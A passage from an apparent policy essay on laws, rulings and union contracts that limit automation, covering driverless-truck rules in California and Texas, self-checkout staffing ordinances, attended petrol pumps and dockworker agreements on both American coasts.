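The number of vehicles one assistant can handle depends on how often they need help. If each of 200 trucks asks for help once every four hours and each request takes six minutes, the requests keep five assistants busy. A company might put eight on each shift, one for every 25 trucks, to avoid queues. But if a closed highway stopped 40 trucks at once, the last ones would wait 24 minutes.

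These figures are only illustrative, and a regulator that wanted to control the real ratio would have to set a limit. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement of the state's new rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), mentions licensing, permits and training for remote staff, but no maximum number of vehicles per worker. But companies must respond to calls from police and other first responders within 30 seconds, so they cannot cut remote staff to almost nothing.

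### California's two vetoes

The first California bill, AB 316, would have banned self-driving heavy vehicles from operating without a person on board. It also would have stopped the state from considering permits for them until 2029, according to Safety+Health's *California governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. The state senate passed it by 36 votes to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it unnecessary in his *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023) because the DMV already had the power to regulate these trucks. He told the state's labour agency to work with interested groups on ways to limit the effect on jobs.

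The legislature tried again with AB 2286, which would have required a safety operator to be physically present in any self-driving vehicle of about 10,000 pounds or more. The state assembly approved it by 70 votes to 1 (Transport Topics, *California Gov. Newsom Again Vetoes Autonomous Truck Bill*), but Newsom vetoed it. In *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), he said that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy self-driving vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting it. He also said the bill's supporters had rejected several rounds of amendments from his office.

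The two vetoes left the decision on driverless trucks to the DMV, whose existing rules excluded heavy vehicles even from testing. The DMV lifted that ban on 28 April 2026. A company must now test its trucks with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service. Each test phase for heavy trucks requires at least 500,000 miles. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that 100,000 of the required miles must be in California.

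The safety driver's job in California is therefore temporary. At an average of 50 miles an hour, 500,000 miles take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. A company that drove only the minimum number of miles in California would provide about one year of that work in the state. AB 2286 would have required an operator in every truck indefinitely. That would have removed most of the financial reason to automate, because the company would have had to pay for both the system and the operator, and the truck would still have had to stop for the operator to rest.

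Aurora and Kodiak, two developers of self-driving trucks, received the first permits in August 2026. Dnistran notes in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California* that they may not test on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, except on a direct route between destinations. The 2024 draft would have confined heavy trucks to roads with limits of at least 50.

The Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, had sued the DMV days earlier, as CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* and Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reported. According to a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, 铅笔如有神助 (2026), *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批*, the union's two main complaints are that the DMV evaded a duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless trucks, and that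 it took too little account of the danger to other road users. The first complaint could delay the rules if a court agrees, but it would not require the DMV to prevent job losses. The DMV could publish a study that predicts thousands of lost jobs and then adopt the same rules again.

In Nevada, the Teamsters supported SB 395, which would have required a trained safety operator behind the wheel of every commercial vehicle over 26,000 pounds. The bill passed the state senate but not the assembly, according to Hayek (2026) in *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*.

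### Boston's proposal and a national standard

Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance on self-driving cars in 2025, while Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was mapping and testing there. It would bar the cars until the city had studied the effect on ride-share drivers' employment and set up a permit system. After that, every car would still need an operator on board who could intervene, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). *Driverless Cars* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, adds that the committee advising the mayor would have to include four labour organisations, among them the Teamsters and the App Drivers Union.

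Unusually, the sponsors said openly that they wanted to protect drivers' jobs. More than 40% of the 91 million ride-share trips in Massachusetts in 2024 began in Boston, according to GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025). If each of those roughly 36 million trips takes a driver half an hour, including the wait for a passenger, they amount to about 9,000 full-time driving jobs.

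Few of those drivers would become safety operators. A robotaxi with an employee in it costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, so Waymo would probably stay away and the existing drivers would keep driving their own cars. The operator requirement would in practice be a ban, and Waymo's spokesman called it one in a post on X quoted by Claims Journal (2025). He said that Boston would be acting "based entirely on vibes" and that the company's cars improve safety.

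Marginal Revolution's *Red Flags for Waymo in Boston* (2025), a post on an economics blog, compares the proposal to a British law of 1865 that required three attendants for each road locomotive, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The comparison works as a criticism of the cost, but the purposes may differ. The man with the flag was there to warn people on horseback, and a better engine could make him unnecessary. If the proposal is meant to keep 9,000 people in work, even a perfectly safe robotaxi would not be a reason to repeal the requirement.

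Congress could settle the matter for every state and city. The SELF DRIVE Act, House bill HR 7390, would create a national framework for autonomous vehicles. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses, wants a national standard but opposes this one. According to Land Line's *OOIDA on driverless truck exemption*, the association objects that companies would have to write a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, but no federal official would have to check it. Whether a rule like Boston's survived would depend on how far the final law overrode state and local rules. The Department of Transportation has said it wants to move towards a single national standard, partly because it sees itself in a race with China.

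### The observer in Aurora's cab

Texas let Aurora start without a safety operator. On 27 April 2025 the company began driverless freight runs on the interstate between Dallas and Houston, some with a person in the back seat and some with nobody on board, according to Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption*. Less than three weeks later, Aurora put someone in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the trucks' manufacturer, because of "certain prototype parts" in the vehicle (Urmson 2025, *Updating Our Driverless Operations*). No official had asked for the change. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, said the company was confident that the person was unnecessary.

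The observer's role is unclear. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed, but Urmson wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle". Both may be accurate, since a person in the driver's seat can reach the wheel even if their employer has told them not to use it. According to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025), observers had already been riding in the back seat when Aurora expected bad weather. The truck would pull over by itself, and the observer could then drive it the rest of the way.

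An Aurora spokesperson later said the observers "could be in any seat", because they did not interact with a truck in driverless mode (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). If so, the observers had jobs but no influence on the driving. A law that only required a person in the cab would create many such jobs. To prevent this, the Boston proposal required an operator who could intervene, and the Nevada proposal required a trained operator behind the wheel.

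PACCAR had supported the industry's request to do without roadside triangles, so it was hardly opposed to driverless trucks. It may have been worried about its own liability or reputation. Two California bills had failed to require a person in driverless trucks, but PACCAR got an observer into the ones it built within a few days. In July 2026 Aurora introduced a new fleet designed to run without an observer, using trucks from another manufacturer, International. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*, citing a Morgan Stanley research note, reported that PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved operation without an observer at that point.

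### Three triangles within ten minutes

A much older federal rule was also an obstacle to driverless trucks, because a truck with nobody on board cannot comply with it. To prevent collisions, a truck driver who stops on a highway for anything other than ordinary traffic must set out warning devices within ten minutes, usually three reflective triangles. One goes about 10 feet from the truck and another about 100 feet from it, both towards approaching traffic, and the third goes 100 feet away in the other direction.

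In 2023 Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, to accept flashing amber beacons on the cab instead of the warning devices that drivers must place on the road around a stopped truck. They called compliance "not feasible" without a human on board. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) calls the rule a de facto ban on driverless trucking. That is an exaggeration, since Aurora ran trucks with nobody on board months before it had a waiver.

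Aurora could perhaps have posted workers along the route if the FMCSA had let someone other than the driver place the warning triangles. At 60 miles an hour, a worker can travel ten miles in either direction in ten minutes, so she can cover about 20 miles of road. The route from Dallas to Houston, roughly 240 miles, would need 12 workers on duty. That costs more than hiring drivers for five trucks, but far less than hiring drivers for 200. The triangle rule therefore made the first driverless trucks expensive, but it would not have kept drivers in a large fleet.

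FMCSA may grant an exemption if the substitute is likely to be at least as safe, a test much like the equivalence clause for train crews. It refused one in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024). The companies had asked for a nationwide exemption for the whole industry, with a loosely defined beacon as the substitute. They had submitted two studies, neither of which described the weather. In a study sponsored by Waymo, 48 people drove past a stopped truck on a closed track. Aurora recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted on a Texas interstate and found similar responses to beacons and triangles.

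Aurora sued, then dropped the case after the Trump administration gave it a three-month waiver in October 2025 and extended the waiver several times. On 7 October 2026 the FMCSA granted a five-year exemption to Aurora and any other qualifying company that notifies the agency. The beacons must come on within five minutes, and companies must report relevant crashes within five days, according to The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026).

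Aurora's second application added little new evidence. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the notice of that application, lists the same two studies and a report on the first three months of the waiver. In those months the beacons flashed for nearly ten hours in total, without a malfunction or a collision. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only collision rates above roughly one every three hours of use.

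OOIDA objected that beacons may fail if the truck loses power or lies on its side. The FMCSA answered that people also misplace triangles or are too badly hurt to set them out, and that it had no data showing beacons fail more often (Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light*). In 2024 the agency had expected the companies to show that beacons were as safe as triangles. Its sister agency for railroads made the opposite change that year by no longer asking for proof that one-person crews were dangerous. The tighter beacon specification and the reporting requirements only partly justify the FMCSA's shift.

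Beacons still have a good argument in their favor, because placing triangles means walking beside fast traffic, sometimes at night. But this argument applies equally to trucks with drivers, and the exemption doesn't change those drivers' duty to place triangles. To that extent, OOIDA's complaint about a "corporate carve-out" is fair.

Kostas Giannoulias, a van driver, has challenged the earlier waivers in the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 5 October the court declined to suspend the waivers while it considers the case. He immediately asked it to reconsider, citing internal material that he says came from an Aurora employee.

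### What the crash records can support

The Teamsters argue that driverless vehicles endanger the public and drivers' livelihoods. Tom Mari, who leads the union's Boston-area branch, makes both points in LaborPress' *Teamsters, Labor United Against Waymo Demand Passage of Robotaxi Ordinance in Boston* and adds that the profits go to technology billionaires elsewhere. The companies reply that their systems make roads safer and freight cheaper.

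The main figures for trucks come from Aurora itself, which had completed nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. As with one-person trains, this record is too short to show much about serious accidents. If human truckers have one fatal crash every 60 million miles, a system five times as dangerous would still have about a 96% chance of covering 440,000 miles without a fatal crash. Minor collisions happen more often, so they would provide useful evidence sooner if companies published them in a form that outsiders could compare with human records.

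Aurora's waiver report covers more than 500,000 miles driven between October 2025 and January 2026, but as of April 2026 Aurora had driven only 370,000 driverless miles in total since its launch. At least a quarter of the miles in the report must therefore have been driven with a person in charge. Those miles provide evidence about the beacons but not about what happens when nobody is at the wheel.

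The firm Edge Case has reviewed Aurora's safety case and found it well structured. Such a review can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but the trucks still have to drive more miles to produce good safety statistics. Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026) reports that Aurora is aiming for 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030. At 100,000 miles a year each, 200 trucks would need three years to cover 60 million miles, and 30,000 trucks would need about a week. If regulators wait for good statistics before deciding whether to require operators, the industry may already have reorganised around driverless trucks by then.

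### Whether the work moved to Texas

Operators went where the law allowed them to operate. Kodiak, which is based in Mountain View, California, and Aurora both built up their services in Texas. Many other Californian developers had to test there or in other states, according to FreightWaves, and according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, California lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona. Law was probably not the only reason, since Texas also has long, straight freight routes and Aurora's system could not initially drive in bad weather. Companies moved mostly testing and freight service. Kodiak kept its Mountain View office and began testing around it once it had a permit.

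California's ban delayed driverless trucks, which had been running in Texas for more than a year before California's first tests with a safety driver. It is less clear whether the ban saved driving jobs, because Texas has not yet lost many. If each of Aurora's 200 planned trucks did the work of three drivers, they would replace 600 drivers across several states. At the same rate, 30,000 trucks would replace 90,000 drivers, and a state's restrictions would then have a much larger effect on jobs.

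Even then, a state can protect driving jobs only inside its borders. Aurora's trucks already run between Fort Worth and Phoenix, about 1,000 miles. If California had kept its ban, a load from Fort Worth to Los Angeles could still have travelled to Phoenix without a driver, with a human driving only the last 370 miles or so. The drivers who lost work on the longer leg might well have lived in California. Proposals for countries to coordinate their rules on AI respond to the same problem on a larger scale.

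Taxi jobs are easier to protect locally because a car in Phoenix can't serve a passenger in Boston. An operator requirement in Boston could preserve driving jobs for as long as the city council kept it. Passengers would face higher fares if robotaxis turned out to be cheaper, and more injuries if they turned out to be safer.

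## Staffing rules for self-checkout and petrol stations

A city can protect supermarket cashiers' jobs, much as it can protect taxi drivers' jobs. In August 2025 Long Beach, California, became the first American city to set how many employees a shop must have for its self-checkout machines. Costa Mesa, Santa Ana and the state of Rhode Island had passed similar laws by the end of June 2026. Rules requiring petrol station attendants are much older. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949.

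### What Long Beach requires

The ordinance covers pharmacies and larger food shops. According to Littler's *Checkout Checkmate*, a shop that opens its self-checkout must keep at least one ordinary lane staffed and have one employee supervising for every three machines. That employee may not have other duties that interfere with watching the machines, and managers do not count towards the ratio. Customers may scan at most 15 items, none of which may require identification, carry an anti-theft tag or come from a locked cabinet.

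The city does not enforce these rules. In *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (Modica, 2025), the city manager estimated that enforcement would require three to five more staff and cost $500,000 to $1 million. He recommended private lawsuits instead, so employees and customers can sue. The penalty starts at $100 per employee per day and rises by $100 a day to a maximum of $1,000, which adds up to $5,500 per employee over the first ten days.

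The size of the penalty depends on which employees count. *Costa Mesa passes law regulating self-checkout lanes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes that city's very similar penalty as $100 for each attendant a shop fails to provide. The City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* page applies it to "each employee of the establishment". If a shop with 80 employees lacked one attendant for ten days, it would owe $5,500 on the first reading and $440,000 on the second. A cautious company might close its machines rather than risk a court choosing the second reading.

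### Ten of thirteen shops closed their machines

The ordinance took effect on 22 September 2025. Within days, all four Vons supermarkets in Long Beach and an Albertsons, which belongs to the same company, had shut their self-checkout lanes, the Long Beach Post reported. Vons put up signs attributing the closures to the ordinance's rule on locked items. A spokesman for the California Grocers Association said that a razor blade might be locked up in one shop and not in another, and the machines had to be able to distinguish the two cases. Ralphs, a competitor, kept its lanes open at first.

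The union that sponsored the ordinance, Local 324 of the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), expected the shops to need some time to "work out kinks". Eleven months later, self-checkout was still mostly closed. According to Donegan (2026), in *Monday Morning Coffee*, the city surveyed managers and company representatives from 13 affected shops. Ten said they had closed self-checkout completely, and the others had restricted it.

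Several companies told the city that they had more staff at their checkouts, as the council intended. Respondents also reported longer queues, and some said they would take the rules into account when deciding whether to open more shops in Long Beach. Union representatives said their members had lighter workloads and that shops were safer and gave better service. These are the opinions of interested parties, and the city published only a summary of them. They do not establish how many hours of work the ordinance created, how much longer customers waited, or what happened to prices.

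The evidence on theft is also weak. New Santa Ana's *The Santa Ana City Council is once again aiming to raise your grocery prices* (2026), a blog post opposing Santa Ana's ordinance, cites grocers' internal data showing that theft in Long Beach rose 48% after Long Beach's ordinance. Without dates and a comparison with other cities, these data can't establish that the ordinance caused the rise. Reported shoplifting in Long Beach had already risen 48% between 2023 and 2024, from 1,705 cases to 2,519, before the ordinance existed.

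Closing the machines still serves the purpose of protecting jobs, and may serve it better than compliance. Suppose a shop has six machines, one employee watching them and one cashier. Each machine serves 20 customers an hour and the cashier serves 40, so the two employees can serve 160. To comply, the shop needs three employees, two at the machines and one at the till. If it closes the machines, it needs four cashiers to serve the same number of customers. But it could also employ three, serve 120 an hour and let the queue grow, and the ordinance does not prevent that. The union's political director said he hoped shops would put people back on the tills.

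Councilman Jeff Pettis of Costa Mesa, who works in Long Beach, talked informally to shoppers and grocers there. He said shops that kept their self-checkout machines open had fewer ordinary lanes because they needed the staff to watch the machines. If he is right, the ordinance moved some workers from ordinary lanes to supervising self-checkout.

### Ratios and enforcement in the later laws

Costa Mesa and Santa Ana copied Long Beach's ratio of one employee to three machines, and their ordinances took effect in April and June 2026. Mondaq's *City Of Costa Mesa To Require Staffing For Self-Check Out* says that Costa Mesa's machines must also stand where employees and local police can observe them. In Costa Mesa, a customer or employee can sue only after complaining to the shop's management in person and in writing, and only if the shop has not fixed the problem within 15 days. New Santa Ana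 says that Santa Ana's ordinance gives shops no opportunity to fix a problem before being sued.

Rhode Island's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to grocery shops. It requires one staffed checkout for every three self-checkout machines in use. Anyone monitoring the machines must have no other duties, including running a checkout, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly. With 12 machines open, a shop in Long Beach needs at least four employees to watch them and one cashier. A shop in Rhode Island needs four cashiers, plus anyone it assigns to the machines. The totals are similar, but in Rhode Island most of the employees serve customers at a till.

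*From Long Beach to Providence*, by Rosenquist and Stilley, explains that the law does not apply between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., during states of emergency or in severe weather. Earlier bills were stricter. Legal Newsline's *Rhode Island becomes first state with self-checkout restrictions* reports that the 2023 version required one staffed lane per machine and allowed up to eight machines. The 2025 version required one staffed lane for every two machines and allowed up to six machines.

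A small grocer, Clements Marketplace, told legislators that it had added self-checkout without reducing its checkout staff, but often could not find replacements when employees called in sick. Under the new ratio, a shop with six machines and two cashiers would have to close three machines if one cashier was off sick. The law would lengthen queues when the shop was already short of staff, without putting anyone else to work.

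Rhode Island's Department of Labor and Training can fine shops, so employees do not need a lawyer to enforce the ratio. But the fines are low. A first violation brings a written warning. After that, Rosenquist and Stilley report, the daily fine equals the pay for a four-hour shift at the highest hourly wage for retail clerks, up to $500. At $20 an hour, the fine is $80, far below the cap, while a shop that leaves a till unstaffed from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. saves $240 in wages. A separate clause that treats a failure to correct violations as a deceptive trade practice may be a stronger deterrent.

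More places may adopt staffing rules. In October 2026 a San Francisco supervisor proposed requiring one cashier for every three self-checkout machines (Hughes, 2026, *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts to number of human cashier*). Rosenquist and Stilley list pending measures in Massachusetts, Ohio, New York City and elsewhere, while bills in Connecticut and Washington died when the 2026 sessions ended.

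### Why the cities cite theft

Long Beach presents its "Safe Stores are Staffed Stores" ordinance as a measure against theft. Grocers called it a thinly veiled attempt to make them hire more union labour. The same union had supported a similar state bill in 2024, arguing with its allies mainly that self-checkout undermines good jobs.

The city had a legal reason to emphasise theft. California cities may regulate businesses to protect health, safety and welfare, but a rule must be "rationally related to a legitimate governmental purpose". Modica expected grocers to sue, and told the council to consider whether the facts reasonably connected staffing with public safety. He did not find much to support that connection. The council's sources included a survey of 93 retailers in various countries that attributed 20 to 25% of their losses to self-checkout, but nothing specific to self-checkout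 in Long Beach. The survey's figure means little without the share of sales that went through the machines. Police records do not show which kind of checkout a thief used, and reported shoplifting had fallen from 819 cases in the first part of 2024 to 753 in the same period of 2025.

The legal test is lenient, so weak evidence may be enough. A court applied it to Long Beach's pandemic ordinance on extra pay for grocery workers and accepted that retaining frontline workers was a legitimate goal. That precedent suggests a city might also defend a self-checkout rule on openly economic grounds, although persuading people to keep working in a pandemic is different from protecting their jobs from automation.

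Making theft prevention the ordinance's purpose affected its contents. The ban on selling locked items through self-checkout is a sensible precaution against theft, and Vons blamed it for the closure of its machines. Other provisions are better suited to protecting jobs. Managers do not count toward the required staff, though a manager standing beside the machines would probably deter theft as well as a clerk would. The ordinance also appears to have no equivalence clause like the one in the federal train crew rule, which is based on safety, so a shop with cameras that caught every unscanned item would still need one employee for every three machines.

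It is also unclear how an attendant would prevent theft. In LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation to impose new check-out lane rules*, the grocers' spokesman says most shops discourage employees from intervening. An attendant could still deter customers who would skip an item if nobody were watching, and help those who skip one by mistake, but would do little about someone who walks out with a full trolley.

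Rhode Island was more open about its aims. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) is in the labour section of the state code, and its House sponsor, Megan Cotter, called self-checkout "a jobs issue". Governor Dan McKee said that the state was protecting jobs and strengthening customer service. A chamber of commerce objected that the law had nothing to do with health and safety. This openness should at least make the law easier to evaluate, since the state could compare cashiers' paid hours before and after January 2027. Long Beach's rule could be called a success if it either reduced theft or added jobs, even if it did not do both.

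### Seventy-five years of attended petrol pumps

New Jersey and Oregon banned self-service petrol around 1950, officially because of the risk of fire. Drivers in almost every other state have filled their own tanks for decades, so the safety argument is weak, but New Jersey has kept its ban. Oregon relaxed its ban in rural areas first, then let stations across the state offer self-service in 2023. In the more populous counties, stations must still staff at least half of their pumps and charge the same price for self-service and attended service.

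*The Impact of Self-Service Bans in the Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000) compared the two states with others and estimated that the bans cost drivers a few cents a gallon. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) measured the effect of self-service on jobs, using US Census records of individual stations from 1977 to 1992. Stations with self-service employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than similar stations without it. The difference may be larger now because drivers can pay by card at the pump, whereas most then had to pay an employee.

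Suppose a ban on self-service adds four cents a gallon and a station sells 120,000 gallons a month. Its customers pay $4,800 more, enough for 240 hours of work at $20 an hour, or nearly one and a half full-time jobs. A driver who buys 40 gallons a month pays only $1.60 more, which may be why the bans lasted so long after their original reason had faded.

In repeated polls, most New Jersey residents have said they like having someone else pump their petrol. They have little experience of self-service in their own state, and pollsters seldom ask them to choose between an attendant and a lower price. Oregon drivers can now choose between self-service and an attendant, but stations must charge the same price for both, so drivers' choices do not show how much they would pay for an attendant.

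### Whether anyone values the work

Critics say the self-checkout laws create jobs nobody needs. The Los Angeles Times' *Law regulating self-checkout stands in Costa Mesa advances* (2026) reports that a representative of Kroger, which owns Ralphs, asked at a hearing whether the city would next decide how many ice cream scoopers a sweet shop needs. His objection fits the job of an employee who stands beside three machines and may do nothing that distracts her from them, which New Santa Ana calls the most boring job in retail.

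At the same hearing, an employee of a Vons in Costa Mesa described working without such a rule. She watched eight self-checkout machines and another checkstand, looked after three locked cases, answered the phone and unlocked trolleys. "That's 13 things I have to do at one time by myself," she said. Her account suggests that the work exists and that the shop gave too much of it to one person. In a statement by UFCW Local 324 (2025), cashiers in Long Beach said they faced thieves and hostile customers alone, and one said that such situations calm down quickly when colleagues are nearby. These witnesses came from the union's campaign, but their accounts of their workload and their fear of being alone are plausible. One employee for every four or five machines might have solved much of the problem at a lower cost, but no city seems to have tested which ratio is enough.

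Reason's *Rhode Island Is Regulating Grocery Checkout Lines Now* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by NCR Voyix, which sells self-checkout machines, in which 43% of shoppers preferred self-checkout and the other 57% preferred a cashier or had no preference. In a later survey by the same company, 36% of those who preferred self-checkout gave shorter queues as a reason. But queues for cashiers are longer when a shop employs fewer of them, so some of these customers may prefer self-checkout only because the shop has closed the other lanes. Some older or disabled customers may be unable to use the machines without help, and a staffed lane matters more to them than saving a few minutes.

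Suppose a staffing rule requires a shop that sells $70,000 of goods a day to add one employee for 14 hours a day, at a daily cost of $350. The shop could recover the cost by charging 50 cents more on a $100 basket. If competition from shops outside the city prevented that, the extra employee would take nearly a quarter of the shop's profit, at the industry's average margin of 2.1%.

Requiring a staffed lane is easier to defend than requiring a fixed number of attendants, because customers who want a cashier use the lane directly. In the version Modica described, California's pending state bill, SB 442, would require one staffed lane whenever self-checkout is open, but would not set a ratio of staff to machines. This would give customers a choice at little cost, but a large supermarket could comply with a single cashier and forty machines.

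## Agreements and rulings that protect jobs from automation

Dockworkers have more bargaining power than supermarket cashiers because their strikes can close every port on a coast. American dockworkers have used that power to negotiate over which machines their employers may install. The current contract on the East and Gulf Coasts keeps people operating the cranes until 2030. On the West Coast, the union gave up many of its staffing rules in 1960 in return for guaranteed pay and early retirement. Employees with less bargaining power depend on courts and legislatures. In 2026, a Chinese court ruled on the dismissal of a man whose work AI had taken over, and California passed a law on layoffs caused by automation.

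### What the East Coast contract forbids

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. After a three-day strike in October 2024, it agreed to a six-year contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for shipping lines and terminal operators. The contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

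USMX's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment until 30 September 2030. It defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". Read literally, this prohibits very little, because a terminal where one person supervised a hundred machines would still have some human interaction.

Two narrower rules also protect jobs. The first bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. The second lets terminals install new yard cranes, which stack containers on land, and operate them remotely. But an operator must control the crane's vertical and horizontal movements when it serves a ship or a truck, and there must be at least one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving both at once. According to an appendix, terminals do not need full automation to stack containers densely, because people can place them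 two inches apart with the help of cameras and sensors.

Suppose a terminal installs 20 new yard cranes with software that would let one person run five. It must use 20 operators while serving both ships and trucks, even though four could run all the cranes. When it is serving only a ship, perhaps at night, local negotiators set the number, subject to approval by both national bodies. Unlike the federal rule on train crews, this staffing requirement has no equivalence clause.

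### How the two sides settle disputes over new machines

An employer that wants any other new technology must notify the union before buying it, describe its effects and propose how many people will work with it. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute. If the committee also fails, the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30 days. The arbitrator must issue a binding ruling within 30 days after the arbitration ends. The union can therefore delay a permitted machine for about seven months, plus the time the hearings take, but it apparently cannot block one indefinitely. Employers can skip this procedure for minor technology that reduces neither staff nor hours if both sides' chairmen agree.

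The ILA can also demand an audit by an outside firm that the two sides choose jointly. A terminal that has broken the rules must pay $10,000 a day into a local fund that supplements dockworkers' wages. The top basic wage has been $54 an hour since October 2026, or $432 for an eight-hour shift, so a terminal would have to eliminate more than 23 shifts a day to save more than the penalty. If a terminal refuses to acknowledge a violation, the union may withhold labour, which could cost the terminal far more.

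The contract does not provide the "full protection against automation" that the International Longshoremen's Association quotes its president, Harold Daggett, as claiming. The union has agreed to partly automated yard cranes, although The Maritime Executive points out that it had earlier refused even partial automation. The contract's article on technology is less definite than Fortune's (2025) report that ports must hire new workers when they introduce new technology. It requires the parties to settle staffing levels and identify any new work, but sets no general hiring quota. The two sides have committed only to developing a way to audit the jobs that technology creates.

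The staffing rules protect people who have not yet joined the industry. A terminal must keep someone in charge of a new yard crane even after its first operator retires. New workers have started at $30 an hour since October 2026 and take four years to reach the top rate. The protection lasts only as long as the contract, so the union will have to bargain for it again in 2030.

### What the West Coast union sold in 1960

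West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU). Its old work rules limited the weight of many loads and sometimes required workers to handle the same cargo more than once. Under a practice called "four-on four-off", half the men in a ship's hold rested while the other half worked. In October 1960 the union agreed to give up such restrictions.

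The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers use labour-saving machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men". It kept some minimum crew sizes: a basic gang had four men in the hold, with two more to unload cargo by hand and four more to load it by hand. The union could still file a grievance if individual workers had to work too hard, and it promised not to use health and safety as "a gimmick".

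In return, the employers financed a fund with $1.5 million they had already collected and $5 million a year for five and a half years, totaling $29 million. One part guaranteed dockworkers pay for a set number of hours a week if the new methods reduced their work, but not if a decline in trade did. The other part paid for benefits such as early retirement. If the fund ran short, the guarantees and benefits would shrink in proportion, so the employers knew the most they would have to pay. They could also withhold up to $13,650 for each day that a local union stopped work in breach of the agreement.

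According to *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, on the local history site FoundSF, the agreement saved the industry about $200 million over the same period. If so, the fund gave dockworkers less than 15 cents of every dollar saved, or about $1,800 for each of roughly 16,000 registered workers. That share looks low, but the union's leaders believed they could not resist mechanization indefinitely, and waiting might have weakened their bargaining position.

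The money went to "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, "minus attrition". The fund paid nothing to casual or partially registered workers, although the employers needed fewer of them too, or to anyone who might have joined the industry later. In effect, the union's members had sold jobs that other people would have held after them.

### Dockworker numbers after the deal

The West Coast, which accepted machines, lost a smaller share of its dockworkers in the 1960s than the East and Gulf Coasts, which resisted them. The number of registered workers on the West Coast fell by 10% between 1960 and 1970, from 16,002 to 14,381, according to figures in AJOT (2023), a transport trade journal. On the East and Gulf Coasts, it fell by 35%, from 27,998 to 18,197.

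This does not show that selling the work rules saved jobs, because fast-growing trade with Asia was also bringing more cargo to the West Coast. The two coasts' policies also differed less than it seems, since the East Coast union took money for accepting machines too. In November 1960 arbitrators made New York employers pay up to a dollar a ton on containers that other workers had filled away from the pier. The current East Coast contract still includes payments that grew out of that decision.

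Over a longer period, West Coast employment fell much further. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Update* (2000) reports 14,016 registered longshoremen in 1952 and 7,599 in March 2000, a fall of 46%. San Francisco's local union shrank from 5,308 to 1,056, while Los Angeles and Long Beach grew to 4,200, more than half of the coast's total. Employment then recovered, and by December 2022 the ports had more than 16,850 registered longshoremen, clerks and foremen, 54% more than when a 2002 agreement brought in much more technology, according to the Pacific Maritime Association. Growth in cargo could have produced this increase even if each machine reduced the labour needed per container, so the figure does not prove that automation creates jobs, although the employers' association and the ports' customers have reason to welcome it as proof.

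The union later tried to recover some of what it had sold. In July 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers went on strike, mainly over who would pack and unpack containers. The strike closed the West Coast's ports for 134 days in all. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974) records that the settlement guaranteed fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week and partly registered workers 18 hours. The settlement also reserved much of the container work near the ports for union members, but a federal judge struck down those provisions within months.

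West Coast dockworkers kept a pay guarantee, which now also covers people who cannot get full-time work because of technology, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Unparalleled Wages & Benefits for West Coast Waterfront Workers*. They have had less success recovering jobs lost to automation. In 2023 their union won a set number of mechanics at automated terminals but offset little of the automation it had allowed earlier, S&P Global reported.

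A union that sells a role keeps the money for good but may never get the role back. Keeping the role means defending it every time the contract expires. Selling may well be the better choice for a worker five years from retirement. A 20-year-old who hopes to work on the docks has no vote on the decision and gains only if the union keeps the role.

### China's ruling on replacement by AI

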